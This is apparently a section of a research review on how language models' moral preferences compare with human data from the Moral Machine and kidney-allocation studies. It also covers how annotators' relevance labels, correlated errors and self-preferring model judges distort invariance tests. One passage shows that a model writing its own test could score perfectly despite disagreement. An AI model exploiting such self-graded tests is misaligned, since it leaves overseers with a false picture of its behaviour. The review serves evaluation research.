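In the basic design, two candidates differ in one feature and the respondent must choose between them. Other details are either the same for both or vary at random. The preference share p is the fraction of choices that go to one side, such as the younger candidates. If p is 0.5, age made no difference on average. If it is 0 or 1, age decided every case. Many studies instead report an effect, which is the gap between the two sides' chances:

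effect = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

An effect of 0 therefore corresponds to a share of 0.5, and an effect of 0.49 to a share of 0.745.

A share of 0.5 is weaker evidence than it seems that a model considers a feature irrelevant. A model that saves girls before old women but old men before boys can score 0.5 on age, even though its choice depends on age in every case. A model that always picks the first option also scores 0.5 if the researchers show each pair in both orders.

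For a group of people, the effect also sets a lower limit on the share who find the feature relevant. Suppose that a fraction u always saves the younger candidate and everyone else ignores age. Then p = u + (1 − u)/2, and the effect is u. A smaller fraction could not produce the same effect, because these people already save the younger candidate every time. An effect of 0.49 therefore means that age matters to at least 49 percent of respondents, and possibly to all of them, if each is weighted by the number of choices they made.

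### What people chose in the Moral Machine

The largest set of human choices comes from an online game described in *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018). Players chose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The game collected 39.61 million decisions from over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Each session had 13 dilemmas, including two each on species, number of lives, age, sex, fitness and social status. The game also randomly varied whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve.

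Players most strongly favored humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. The effect of age was 0.49, so players spared the younger side about three-quarters of the time. Preferences for women, fit people and people of high status were weaker but clear.

On this evidence, age is a disputed feature. In 2017, a German ethics commission proposed rules for automated driving that prohibit any distinction based on personal features such as age. An evaluator who followed those rules would label age irrelevant, while at least 49 percent of players, weighted by their choices, gave it some weight. (Whether the players' view should bind the evaluator is a separate question.)

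Awad and colleagues then found three clusters among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with a history of French influence. The preferences for the young and for people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern. Players in the Southern cluster also showed a strong preference for women and for fit people, and a weaker preference for humans over pets. The preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for people who crossed legally over jaywalkers hardly differed among the three clusters.

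Differences within countries were small by comparison. Almost 493,000 players answered questions about their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion. None of these traits changed any effect by as much as 0.1, and none reversed the direction of a preference. For example, men and women both preferred to save women, though the preference was stronger among women.

The published comparison of clusters is easy to misread because it plots each cluster's distance from the average country in standard deviations. A cluster can be far below average on a feature and still give it a lot of weight. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) also uses a relative scale, on which the country with the weakest preference for a feature scores 0 and the one with the strongest scores 1. Japan has the weakest preference of the 130 countries for saving the larger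 group, so it scores 0. Yet its effect is 0.374, which means that Japanese players saved the larger group about 69 percent of the time. At least 37 percent of them, weighted by their choices, must therefore have found group size relevant.

The clusters therefore differ mainly in how much weight they give each feature. It is harder to tell whether they also disagree about which features are relevant, because players could not answer that a feature should not count.

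The players were also volunteers. Awad and colleagues describe them as probably close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who take an interest in driverless cars, and warn policymakers against treating the results as definitive. The number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. The World Values Survey offers some support for the data, since countries that resemble the United States on that survey also tended to make choices similar to American players' in the game (a correlation of 0.49). But a Pakistani who plays an online game about self-driving cars may have more in common with an American player than most Pakistanis do, so the true differences between countries could be larger.

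### Nineteen models in 107 languages

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, turned the game's dilemmas into text and gave them to 19 models, all now old, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama. Their dataset, MultiTP, contains 460 short cases in each of 107 languages, each presented with its options in both orders, for a total of 98,440 prompts. The translations came from Google Translate, and crowdworkers rated their quality in 44 of the languages.

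For each model, the team recorded six preference shares: how often it saved humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, and high status over low. Their misalignment score is the Euclidean distance between the model's six shares and the human ones, the same measure that Zewail and colleagues used for moral values. The score runs from 0 to √6, or about 2.45. Only Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B scored below 0.6, and GPT-4o Mini scored highest.

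Judging whether a distance of 0.6 out of 2.45 is small requires a baseline. The table below uses the rounded human effects that bin Ahmad and Takemoto report in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024). The last two columns show how far two imaginary respondents would be from people on each feature. One flips a coin every time, and the other always sides with the human majority.

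| Feature | Human effect | Human share | Gap for the coin-flipper | Gap for the majority-follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Young over old | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| High status over low | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Fit over less fit | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
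| **Distance** | | | **0.56** | **0.78** |

The coin-flipper, for whom no feature is relevant, is closer to people than at least 16 of the 19 models. The majority-follower, who agrees with most people about everything, does considerably worse. These comparisons are approximate because Jin and colleagues compared models with individual countries and then averaged the results. But even the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.58 in English, about the same as the coin-flipper.

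This affects how to read GPT-4o Mini's high score, which Jin and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity. The model tended to treat features as all-or-nothing and always saved humans over pets. The models furthest from people generally favored the same groups as people did (women, the young and those of high status), but much more strongly. Of the models' preferences, those on sex correlated most closely with the overall score (0.87). The table suggests this is because people are almost evenly split on sex, so a model that always saves women differs from them most on that feature.

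This all-or-nothing behavior may come partly from the method, because the team set the models to give their most probable answer. A slight leaning toward the young could therefore become a share of 1. A single person with firm views would also score near 0 or 1 on many features. Whatever its cause, the behavior matters for an invariance test, because a model that always saves women will change its verdict whenever the evaluator swaps the sexes of the two candidates and nothing else outweighs the swap.

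Most models did no worse in languages with fewer speakers. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.68 in Spanish and 0.54 in Arabic, but 0.37 in Luxembourgish and 0.54 in Bosnian, where lower scores are closer to human judgments. This is evidence against the assumption that models must be less human-like in smaller languages. It is weaker evidence about a Western lean, since Luxembourgish, Icelandic and Catalan are small languages with Western speakers. Jin and colleagues also mapped the scores by country and found no strong link with economic development, which is more relevant to that question. But as in the study by Vicario and colleagues, countries that share a language share much of their score.

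The features that mattered varied by language. Llama 3.1 70B saved fit and less fit people about equally often when prompted in one group of languages that includes Hungarian and Kazakh, but fitness affected its choices in others. An evaluator who checks a feature only in English can't assume the result holds in other languages.

Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, ran a similar test in the game's ten languages. None of their models reproduced the three human clusters. In a real example of the coin-flipper problem, three models answered more or less at random, yet their average error was smaller than GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

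The strangest result is for Llama 3 70B, which was one of the three models closest to people in MultiTP but the furthest from them in the study by Vida and colleagues. There it preferred to save pets over humans and fewer people over more. Its error of 0.672 was about twice that of the models that answered at random (0.32 to 0.34), as one would expect if its preferences were roughly the reverse of people's. Perhaps it misread the task and named the group to save instead of the outcome it preferred. The researchers did not test this explanation, but they suspect that wording explains why their results for GPT-3.5 Turbo differ from earlier ones. Their prompt told the model that it was a self-driving car, whereas the earlier study asked which case was better for autonomous driving.

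### Larger comparisons of models

Kazuhiro Takemoto's group in Japan has run the most extensive comparisons, all against the game's worldwide average. In the first, bin Ahmad and Takemoto tested 52 models on 5,000 to 50,000 dilemmas each and measured nine effects, adding legality, passengers versus pedestrians, and swerving to the six above.

Most models had the same broad priorities as people but exaggerated them. GPT-4's effects for species and number of lives were above 0.9, compared with 0.6 or 0.7 for people, and its preference for women was 0.4, compared with 0.1 for people. GPT-4o's effect for age was smaller than people's, at 0.2 compared with 0.5.

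Some models reversed the human preferences on fitness and status. Claude 3 Opus and two related models tended to save heavier people and those of lower status, with effects of about −0.5 for fitness and −0.3 for status. The corresponding human effects were 0.2 and 0.3. The researchers suggest that these models protect groups they treat as vulnerable. An evaluator who tested only for bias toward high-status people would have missed this effect.

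Updates did not reliably bring models closer to human judgments. The distance fell from 1.2 to 0.9 between Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it rose from 1.1 to 2.0 over two updates of Google's smallest Gemma model. Updates could also change how much a particular feature mattered. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 strongly favored people who crossed legally (0.7), but in later versions the effect was about zero.

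Across the nine effects, a model that chose at random would be about 1.2 from the human average. GPT-4 was much closer, at 0.6 to 0.8, and the median company-owned model was at 0.9. The median open-weight model was at 1.2, no closer than random choice.

A follow-up covers 75 configurations, most of them released in 2024 and 2025. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, finds that distance D falls with model size S roughly as

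D ∝ S^(−0.10)

A model ten times larger is about 21 percent closer to the human average, and one a hundred times larger is about 37 percent closer. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially the smaller ones. Release date made no difference after controlling for size.

Takemoto points out that the human data come mostly from Western countries and that the score is not a universal moral standard. If larger models approach an average dominated by Western volunteers, the same trend could count as better alignment or as a growing skew. Takemoto notes that the trend might look different if measured against particular regions, but leaves that comparison to others.

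### Who gets the kidney?

Studies of organ allocation are closer to this reference's opening case, and they include dependents. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) used 14 pairs of patients from an earlier study of human choices. Each patient had an age (18, 32, 55 or 90), a number of drinks per day before diagnosis (0, 1 or 2) and a number of dependents (0, 1 or 2). In nine pairs the patients differed in only one feature, and the other five required a trade-off. The researchers gave each model the whole series 60 times.

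When patients differed only in age or only in drinking, the models mostly agreed with the human majority, favoring younger patients and lighter drinkers. They disagreed with each other about dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependents, unlike the human majority, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was inconsistent. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models favored the patient with more dependents when nothing else differed, but their choices differed from people's when age or drinking also varied.

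Claude 3.5 Haiku chose like Dov, the imaginary judge who counts dependents against a patient. GPT-4o and the DeepSeek models seem to agree with people on whether dependents are relevant and in which direction they count, but not on how much. Dickerson and colleagues suggest that some models treat family ties as less important than people do. That can't fully explain Claude 3.5 Haiku's choices, because a model that consistently picks the patient with fewer dependents is giving weight to dependents.

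People's answers also varied more than those of any of the eight models. Across the 14 pairs, 17.3 percent of human answers went to the less popular patient, compared with 0.2 to 6.2 percent of each model's answers. The less popular patient was evidently determined separately for each model, because Claude 3.5 Haiku opposed people on dependents and still scored only 6.2 percent. A low percentage therefore shows that a model chose consistently, but not that it agreed with people.

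One could object that the comparison is unfair because 60 runs of one model are not 60 people. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would query a single system repeatedly, so what matters is whether that system's answers reflect the range of human views. This is a fair point about deployment, but it doesn't help establish relevance, since every person in a population split 83 to 17 may be as consistent as a model.

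#### One feature that decides everything

In a second experiment, patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and were either healthy or had skin cancer in remission. This gave eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. The team compared the choices of 289 people with those from 30 runs of each model.

People and models agreed on which two kinds of patient ranked highest and which two ranked lowest. For the kinds in between, people generally gave more weight to age than to drinking, while many models did the reverse. People also made exceptions, and might choose a 70-year-old over a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer. The DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker.

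This pattern can make the result of an invariance test depend on the evaluator's choice of base case. Suppose a model always favors the younger patient and uses the number of dependents only to break ties. If B is a year older than A, giving B three dependents will never change the verdict, so the model passes. If both are 45, the same edit will change the verdict every time, and the model fails.

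The models also disagreed with people on pairs of patients that earlier research had designed to be controversial. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours the patient would work after the transplant, and less to waiting time and obesity. When one patient was better on every count, people agreed with each other more than 90 percent of the time, and the models agreed with them. Easy cases are therefore a poor test of whether a model shares a population's sense of relevance.

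#### Training on human choices

The team then trained four smaller open-weight models on kidney decisions by 132 people. Each person had judged 40 pairs. The models learned from the first 30 and predicted the last 10. In one version, people had to choose a patient, and in the other, they could also flip a coin. The table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly.

| Model | Two options: before | Two options: after | With coin flip: before | With coin flip: after |
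|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.3 | 69.3 | 40.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9 | 73.6 | 45.9 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 58.0 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 65.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.1 | 72.1 | 41.4 | 56.4 |

Before training, the models were barely better than chance at the first task. Afterwards, they moved toward the human preference for lighter drinkers and for patients with more dependents. But a simple decision tree using only the same data did as well as the best model (77.6 and 64.4 percent), so the improvement probably reflects a few simple rules.

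The models did not learn to predict when people hesitate. More than 60 percent of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they failed to flip a coin in more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had flipped one. The test also used later choices by the same people, so it shows that a model can learn the preferences of one group. According to Dickerson and colleagues, the human data come mainly from WEIRD populations. The same training could therefore give a model a new skew.

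### People who disagree about what may count

Forced choices can't reveal whether a person thinks a feature *should* count. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public, who had to imagine helping a hospital write its rules for allocating kidneys. The interviewers asked which features the rules should and should not consider before showing them pairs of patients.

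Twelve of the 20 gave reasons for counting dependents, mostly that a transplant would then help more people or keep children out of foster care. Others thought dependents were medically irrelevant, or that counting them would be unfair to people without children. They disagreed just as much about lifestyle and criminal record. Almost everyone brought up age as relevant, but several worried about discrimination, and two wanted it to count only against patients who were much older than others.

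Even the people who agreed that dependents were relevant meant different things. Three cared only about whether a patient had any, and two gave priority to patients whose dependents were young. Changing the number of dependents from zero to three is relevant to all of these people, but changing it from one to three is irrelevant to the first three. An evaluator therefore needs to ask about the exact change that the test makes, rather than about "number of dependents" in general.

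Almost all participants said without prompting that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should play no part in deciding who gets a kidney. That gives an evaluator some support for labeling these features irrelevant, at least for kidney allocation in the United States. Most participants also rejected using working hours after the transplant, but models in the kidney study gave them more weight than people did. This is one of the clearer cases in which a model annotator might label a feature relevant when people would exclude it.

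The Moral Machine's players favored women by a small margin, in a different kind of dilemma. Some of them may also believe that sex should not count, and may have chosen by sex only because the game gave them no other option. Twenty interviews are too few to establish how common this is, but they show that people within one country can disagree sharply about which features are morally relevant. Four of the participants changed their minds during the conversation.

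### Blame and chance in newer models

The most recent study, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (August 2026), reverses some earlier findings. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce tested 12 models in 19 configurations, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In their scenario, two patients need the same kidney. Patient B used to drink heavily, take drugs or smoke, but has stopped. Patient A never did any of these things. The respondent can give the kidney to A, give it to B, or decide at random.

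In the baseline human study, 67.6 percent of people chose A and 3.2 percent chose B. Most models decided at random nearly every time. Models that reasoned at length chose A in only 9.4 percent of cases, and the other models did so in 24.7 percent. The exceptions were Llama 4 Scout, which almost always chose A, and GPT-5.4-mini, which came closest to people but chose B about 20 percent of the time.

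The models did not deny that B was responsible. In a related set of cases, they rated patients' responsibility for such behavior at 4.43 out of 5 on average, and people rated it at 4.42. But the models considered it unfair to allocate the kidney on that basis, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale of agreement, against 3.9 for people. In most of the written reasoning that the team examined from models that blamed B and still chose at random, the model acknowledged B's responsibility but set it aside for the sake of fairness.

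Yet the models in *Who Gets the Kidney?* favored lighter drinkers and hardly ever flipped a coin. To check whether wording explained the difference, Hosseini and colleagues offered "flip a coin" as the third option, and their models still chose it. The researchers attribute the difference to the cases themselves. In their study, the two patients were otherwise identical, and the description ruled out any difference in the medical effects of B's behavior.

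The interviews help explain this. Some participants in Keswani and colleagues' study cared about drinking as a sign of how well a patient would look after the new kidney, and others as grounds for blame. In the earlier study, drinks per day could stand for either. The newer study removed the medical reason, leaving only blame, and most models gave that no weight. A result for hip replacements, where smoking makes recovery harder, weakly supports this explanation. The models chose A 23 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for kidneys, but a few models account for the rise, and it was not statistically significant. The two kidney studies also used different models, so a change between model generations could explain some of the contrast.

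People and models also disagreed, in the opposite direction, about whether it was relevant that B could have known about the health risk. When the researchers varied this, people's answers barely changed, but the models assigned much less responsibility to patients who had no access to the information. Models that did not reason at length chose A in 12.6 percent of such cases, down from 37.4 percent when B had known. An invariance test that treated B's knowledge as irrelevant would match the human answers and count many of the models' changed verdicts as failures. A test written by one of these models might instead treat B's past behavior as irrelevant and count the typical human response as an error.

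### From a difference to a lean

Studies of choices measure the weight a model gives a feature, which may not match the relevance it states for that feature. Claude 3 Opus showed an effect of about 0.7 in favor of women in the car dilemmas. It might still list a character's sex if asked to add irrelevant details to a case, but the car studies did not test this. Hosseini and colleagues asked models for both choices and opinions about fairness, and the two matched. For other features, an auditor needs stated relevance ratings as well as choices.

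A model can also differ from people without being skewed toward any group of them. The kidney and blame studies each compare models with human samples that are mostly Western. When a model rejects blame as a reason and these people accept it, the model is less like the Westerners in the sample but may not be closer to anyone else. Hosseini and colleagues liken the models' emphasis on informed choice to textbook medical ethics, so the models might most closely match a profession rather than a country. Nobody has given the same cases to bioethicists, or to the public in Nigeria or Japan, and compared how closely the models match each group.

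The Moral Machine data allow GPT-4o to be compared with cultural clusters, but the comparison needs more than one feature. GPT-4o's preference for the young is weaker than the human average, as is the Eastern cluster's. Its strong preference for people who cross legally does not match it to any one cluster, because all three share that preference about equally. Its slight preference for heavier people is the opposite of the average human preference and differs most from the Southern cluster's. An auditor who looked only at age might report an Eastern skew that the other two features do not support.

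## How a skewed relevance label changes a test result

An invariance test can give the wrong result in two ways for a population that disagrees with its relevance labels. A false failure occurs when the test counts a changed verdict as an error, but the population considers the changed feature, such as a kidney patient's dependents, relevant. A missed failure occurs when the model's verdict depends on a feature the population considers irrelevant, such as past drinking, but nobody tests that feature because the annotator labeled it relevant.

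Both errors occur only when the tested model's verdict changes. If dependents don't affect that verdict, a wrong label adds no failure, although the feature still counts as one of those tested.

### An example with 20 features

Suppose a set of cases has 20 features. The annotator labels 12 of them irrelevant, and evaluators test those 12. Populations A and B disagree with some of the labels. The table groups the features by who considers them irrelevant.

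| Number of features | Annotator | Population A | Population B | Verdict shifts on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | 1 |
| 3 | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Relevant | 2 |
| 1 | Irrelevant | Relevant | Relevant | 1 |
| 3 | Relevant (untested) | Relevant | Irrelevant | 2 |
| 5 | Relevant (untested) | Relevant | Relevant | Does not matter |

The verdict shifts on 4 of the 12 features, so the evaluators report a failure rate of 33 percent. Population A rejects the label on one of those 4 features. For A, that shift was not a failure and the feature should not count in the test, so the rate is 3 in 11, or 27 percent.

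Population B rejects four labels, including the one that A rejects, and the verdict shifted on three of those four features. That leaves 1 failure among the 8 remaining tested features, or 12.5 percent. But B also considers three untested features irrelevant, and the verdict shifts on two of them. Including these gives B a full rate of 3 failures in 11, which is again 27 percent.

A and B now have the same failure rate, 27 percent, but they share only one failure. An overall rate shows how many failures there were but not which features they involved, so false and missed failures can cancel out. A developer who saw only the two rates might conclude that the choice of population made no difference. If the developer then fixed all three of A's failures, the model would learn to ignore two features that B considers relevant, and two of B's three failures would remain.

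The overall rate can also mislead someone comparing models. A second model whose verdict shifts on four of the eight features that everyone calls irrelevant, and on nothing else, would also score 33 percent, so the two would tie. But the second model's failure rate would be 4 in 11 (36 percent) for both populations, so both should prefer the first model.

False failures are easier to correct than missed failures. An auditor can ask B to relabel the 12 tested features, then recalculate the rate from the existing results. To find the two missed failures, the auditor has to write new cases and run the model again.

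The annotator's instructions influence which error is more common. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva told their annotator to change one trivial detail, such as the weather or a minor hobby, and to leave alone relationships, intentions and anything else that could affect a moral judgment. Few people would dispute that such details are irrelevant, so false failures should be rare. But because the edits leave relationships alone, they can't reveal that a model favors relatives, even to a population that thinks family ties should not count. The instructions for the second round of edits in MORPH-1K called for features that might matter in other circumstances, so those edits cover a wider range of features but carry a higher risk of false failures.

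Fluri and colleagues mostly preferred rules that always hold, so that every violation is a real error, and accepted that they would find fewer errors. A rule about dependents, however, may hold for only one population.

### Relabeling a real test

No published study appears to have asked a second population to relabel a moral invariance test, so nobody knows how large these errors are in a real benchmark. The closest substitute is a content moderation study by Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022), *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*. They used word lists, a rewriting model and GPT-3 to change the demographic group mentioned in online comments, for example from Christians to Muslims. A toxicity classifier was supposed to treat both versions alike, and the researchers asked crowdworkers, mostly in the United States, whether they agreed with that requirement.

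Five annotators judged each pair in a random test set of 500. By majority vote, they found that 78.8 percent of the pairs deserved equal treatment, and so rejected about 106 of the machine-made labels. Some of the rejected pairs were bad rewrites in which the second comment had little to do with the first, while others raised real disputes about relevance. For example, annotators often objected when "boys" became "Hindus" in a sarcastic remark about fishing trips, because naming a religion can make the remark sound mocking.

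The published figures allow a rough estimate of the false failures. An ordinary classifier, with no fairness training, gave different verdicts on 21.5 percent of all machine-made pairs in the larger test pool, but on only 17.9 percent of the pairs in the 500 that annotators had accepted. If the two samples are comparable, then

share of failures that are false = 1 − (0.788 × 0.179) / 0.215 ≈ 0.34

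About a third of the classifier's reported failures would be false by the annotators' standards, though the margins of error range from a fifth to almost a half. The overall rate would have fallen by less than four points, so a large share of failures can be false without changing that rate much.

This experiment compares machines with one group of people, and a majority vote hides disagreement within that group. In a separate set of 720 pairs, a majority of people favored equal treatment for 97.5 percent of the pairs made by word replacement, but only 85.9 percent of the individual answers favored it.

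One annotator's disagreement can remove most of a category from a test. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) describes a test of model judges that includes edits meant to leave a sentence's claim intact. One kind of edit added a phrase that identified a person or thing more precisely. One annotator said that this changed the claim in 32 of 46 cases, while the other two almost never did. That annotator had agreed well with the others on the main batch, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. By that annotator's standards, a judge marked as failing on any of those 32 edits would be marked wrongly. The disagreement was about meaning rather than morals, and one person's labels can't be generalized to a population.

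People from different countries label the same material differently, at least for hate speech. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023), people from several English-speaking countries labeled the same posts. Randomly formed groups of annotators agreed on 81 percent of labels on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Agreement between countries was about 79 percent, or 2.62 standard deviations lower. The difference is too large to be chance, but it is only two points. If relevance labels behaved similarly, replacing one English-speaking country's labels with another's would change few of them, and the effect on a test would depend on whether the changed labels belonged to the features that shifted the verdict.

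### When annotator and tested model share a skew

In the 20-feature example, the annotator's mistakes had no particular connection to the tested model's behavior. The test result is more misleading when they are connected. If the annotator and the tested model both count past drinking against a patient, the annotator will label it relevant, nobody will test it, and the tested model will pass while still using it.

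Suppose a population considers 100 features irrelevant. The annotator wrongly labels 30 of them relevant, which leaves 70 to test. The tested model's verdict changes in response to 30 of the 100, so the true failure rate for this population is 30 percent. The reported rate depends on how many features the two sets of 30 share.

| Correlation between the two models' errors | Missed failures | Failures found among the 70 | Reported rate |
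|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 21 | 30% |
| 0.21 | 13 | 17 | 24% |
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 0% |

When both models have the same error rate, as here, the relation is simple:

reported rate = true rate × (1 − correlation)

If errors in the test's labels are independent of the tested model's errors, the test misses some failures but still estimates the failure rate correctly. It detects no failures when the two sets of errors are identical. A model that wrote its own test and always acted on its own labels would therefore get a perfect score, even if other people disagreed with its judgments.

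The correlation of 0.21 in the table comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, who measured it between the errors of ten language models acting as judges. They estimate that the ten carry as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for n equally correlated judges gives the same answer:

n / [1 + (n − 1) × 0.21] = 10 / 2.89 ≈ 3.5

At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

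Models also share errors in other measurements. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. An auditor who replaces a weak annotator with a stronger one may therefore get errors more like those of a strong tested model. Changing the type of system may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of judge.

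These studies mostly rely on answer keys or human ratings. For relevance, an "error" is a departure from a particular population's view, and nobody has measured how strongly such departures correlate between an annotator and a tested model. The best available evidence concerns the reasons models give for moral judgments. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had several models judge 500 short moral cases. Three of five annotators from a broadly Central European background also judged each case. A model or annotator that called an act wrong also selected one or more of ten principles, such as harm or promise-keeping. The researchers measured the overlap between two respondents as the number of principles both chose divided by the number either chose.

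The average overlap was 0.687 among Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, 0.420 among the people, and 0.350 between people and models. The three models matched the human majority's verdicts about 88 percent of the time, so comparing verdicts alone would have missed most of this difference.

One part of the study comes close to testing judgments of relevance. In one example, someone asks whether a person is supposed to walk the dog soon, and the person says no, because they walked him yesterday. All the annotators marked this excuse as irrelevant to the duty, while several models marked it as morally wrong. Across such cases, the annotators' most common choice was "irrelevant", at 37.9 percent, but the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0 percent of the time. These models all seem to tend to judge the whole situation when the question is whether one fact bears on it.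 The study had only five annotators, all from one region, so it can't show which population, if any, the models resemble instead.

Models also draw on a narrower range of values than people do. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), the ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of the values in models' explanations, but only 35.2 percent of those in people's. Several models might therefore miss the same feature if it matters because of a less common value, although the study did not have models label features.

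### Does a model do better on its own test?

Research on self-preference tests whether a model favors its own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every model judge in a medical evaluation ranked its own answer more favorably than outside judges did, even when it was not told who wrote each answer. Using another company's model as the judge only partly protects against this bias. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 9 judges with 39 models and found that judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own. A high score can also be deserved, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work showing that simple comparisons fail to separate bias from answer quality.

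A model annotator doesn't score answers, so the effect of writing the test is more relevant here. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, separated the two effects using translation into English from languages such as Bemba and Aymara. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts, and all three translated them. The measure of bias was

self-bias = model's rank on its own test − its average rank on the other models' tests

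Rank 1 is best, so negative self-bias means a model ranks better on its own test. When each model only wrote the texts and independent software scored the translations, self-bias averaged between −0.09 and −0.24 places. When each model also scored the translations, self-bias was between −0.26 and −0.55 places, and each model ranked itself first. The researchers trace part of the advantage to repetitive texts in each model's own style, which are easier for that model to translate.

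A moral test could have the same problem if a model treats details written in its own style as background. But GPT-5.4 came only sixth on MORPH-1K despite writing its cases, so the effect is not automatic. Changing only the annotator of a moral invariance test would show directly how much a model gains from its own relevance labels, but no experiment has done this yet.

### Training a model on the labels

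Developers can use an invariance test to train a model as well as to measure it, in which case whoever labels the features also decides what the model learns to ignore. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for wide use of this kind of training. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes training models to give the same answer whether or not the user says they prefer a wrong one.

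In the 20-feature example, successful training would make the model ignore all 12 features that the annotator called irrelevant, and the reported failure rate would drop from 33 percent to 0. If the model treated the other features as before, B's rate would also improve, from 27 to 18 percent (2 in 11). But the model would ignore four features that B considers relevant, including three that used to affect its verdict. B's failure rate would not reflect this loss, because an invariance test counts only responses to features labeled irrelevant.

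Pres and colleagues recommend combining consistency with an ordinary training objective, so that a model can't succeed by giving the same answer to everything. That protection is weaker for moral cases, which often have no answer key to show where the repeated answer is wrong.

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) provides the best experimental evidence that such training removes too much. Gupta, Zhang and Jin used four methods to train two small models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, to ignore hints such as "I believe the answer is B" in multiple-choice questions. About 80 percent of the hints in training were wrong. Ideally, the models would have learned to resist wrong hints and still benefit from correct ones.

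On questions that the models got wrong without help, training reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones. The difference between the two drops ranged from −0.02 to +0.07 across methods, where a positive number means that correct hints lost more influence. The researchers explain that each training objective is at its minimum when the model ignores the hint altogether. Changing one method's targets to account for whether the hint was correct mostly made the training less effective.

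By analogy, a model trained to ignore dependents when grading exams might also stop considering them when allocating kidneys. This is only an inference, because dependents can be a real reason for a decision, whereas a hint is not valid evidence for an answer. The same experiment also gives reason to doubt that the training would generalize that far. The methods worked well when the hint came before the answer options, as it had in training, but two of them removed less than a tenth of the effect of wrong hints placed at the end of the prompt. A model might therefore pass a repeat of the same test and still give weight to dependents in a differently worded case.

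Dorner and colleagues tested the effect of training on wrong pairs more directly. They penalized their toxicity classifier for giving different scores to the two comments in a pair. When they added 10,000 pairs that matched a toxic comment with a harmless one, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on toxic and on harmless comments) fell from 85.9 to 71.1 percent, with large differences between runs. Filtering the pairs with a model trained on human judgments raised it to 79.3 percent.

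Without the deliberately wrong pairs, filtering made no clear difference, even though annotators had rejected about a fifth of the machine-made labels. Ordinary labeling errors may have little effect on overall accuracy. But this is a weak test, because the filter caught fewer than a third of the pairs that people rejected. A loss that affected only a few features would also barely change average accuracy.

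An older study of image classifiers, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), found the same trade-off. It tested models whose designers had guaranteed that small changes to an image would not change their answers. When the researchers made small changes that altered what people saw in an image, the models kept their original answers, which no longer matched what people saw.

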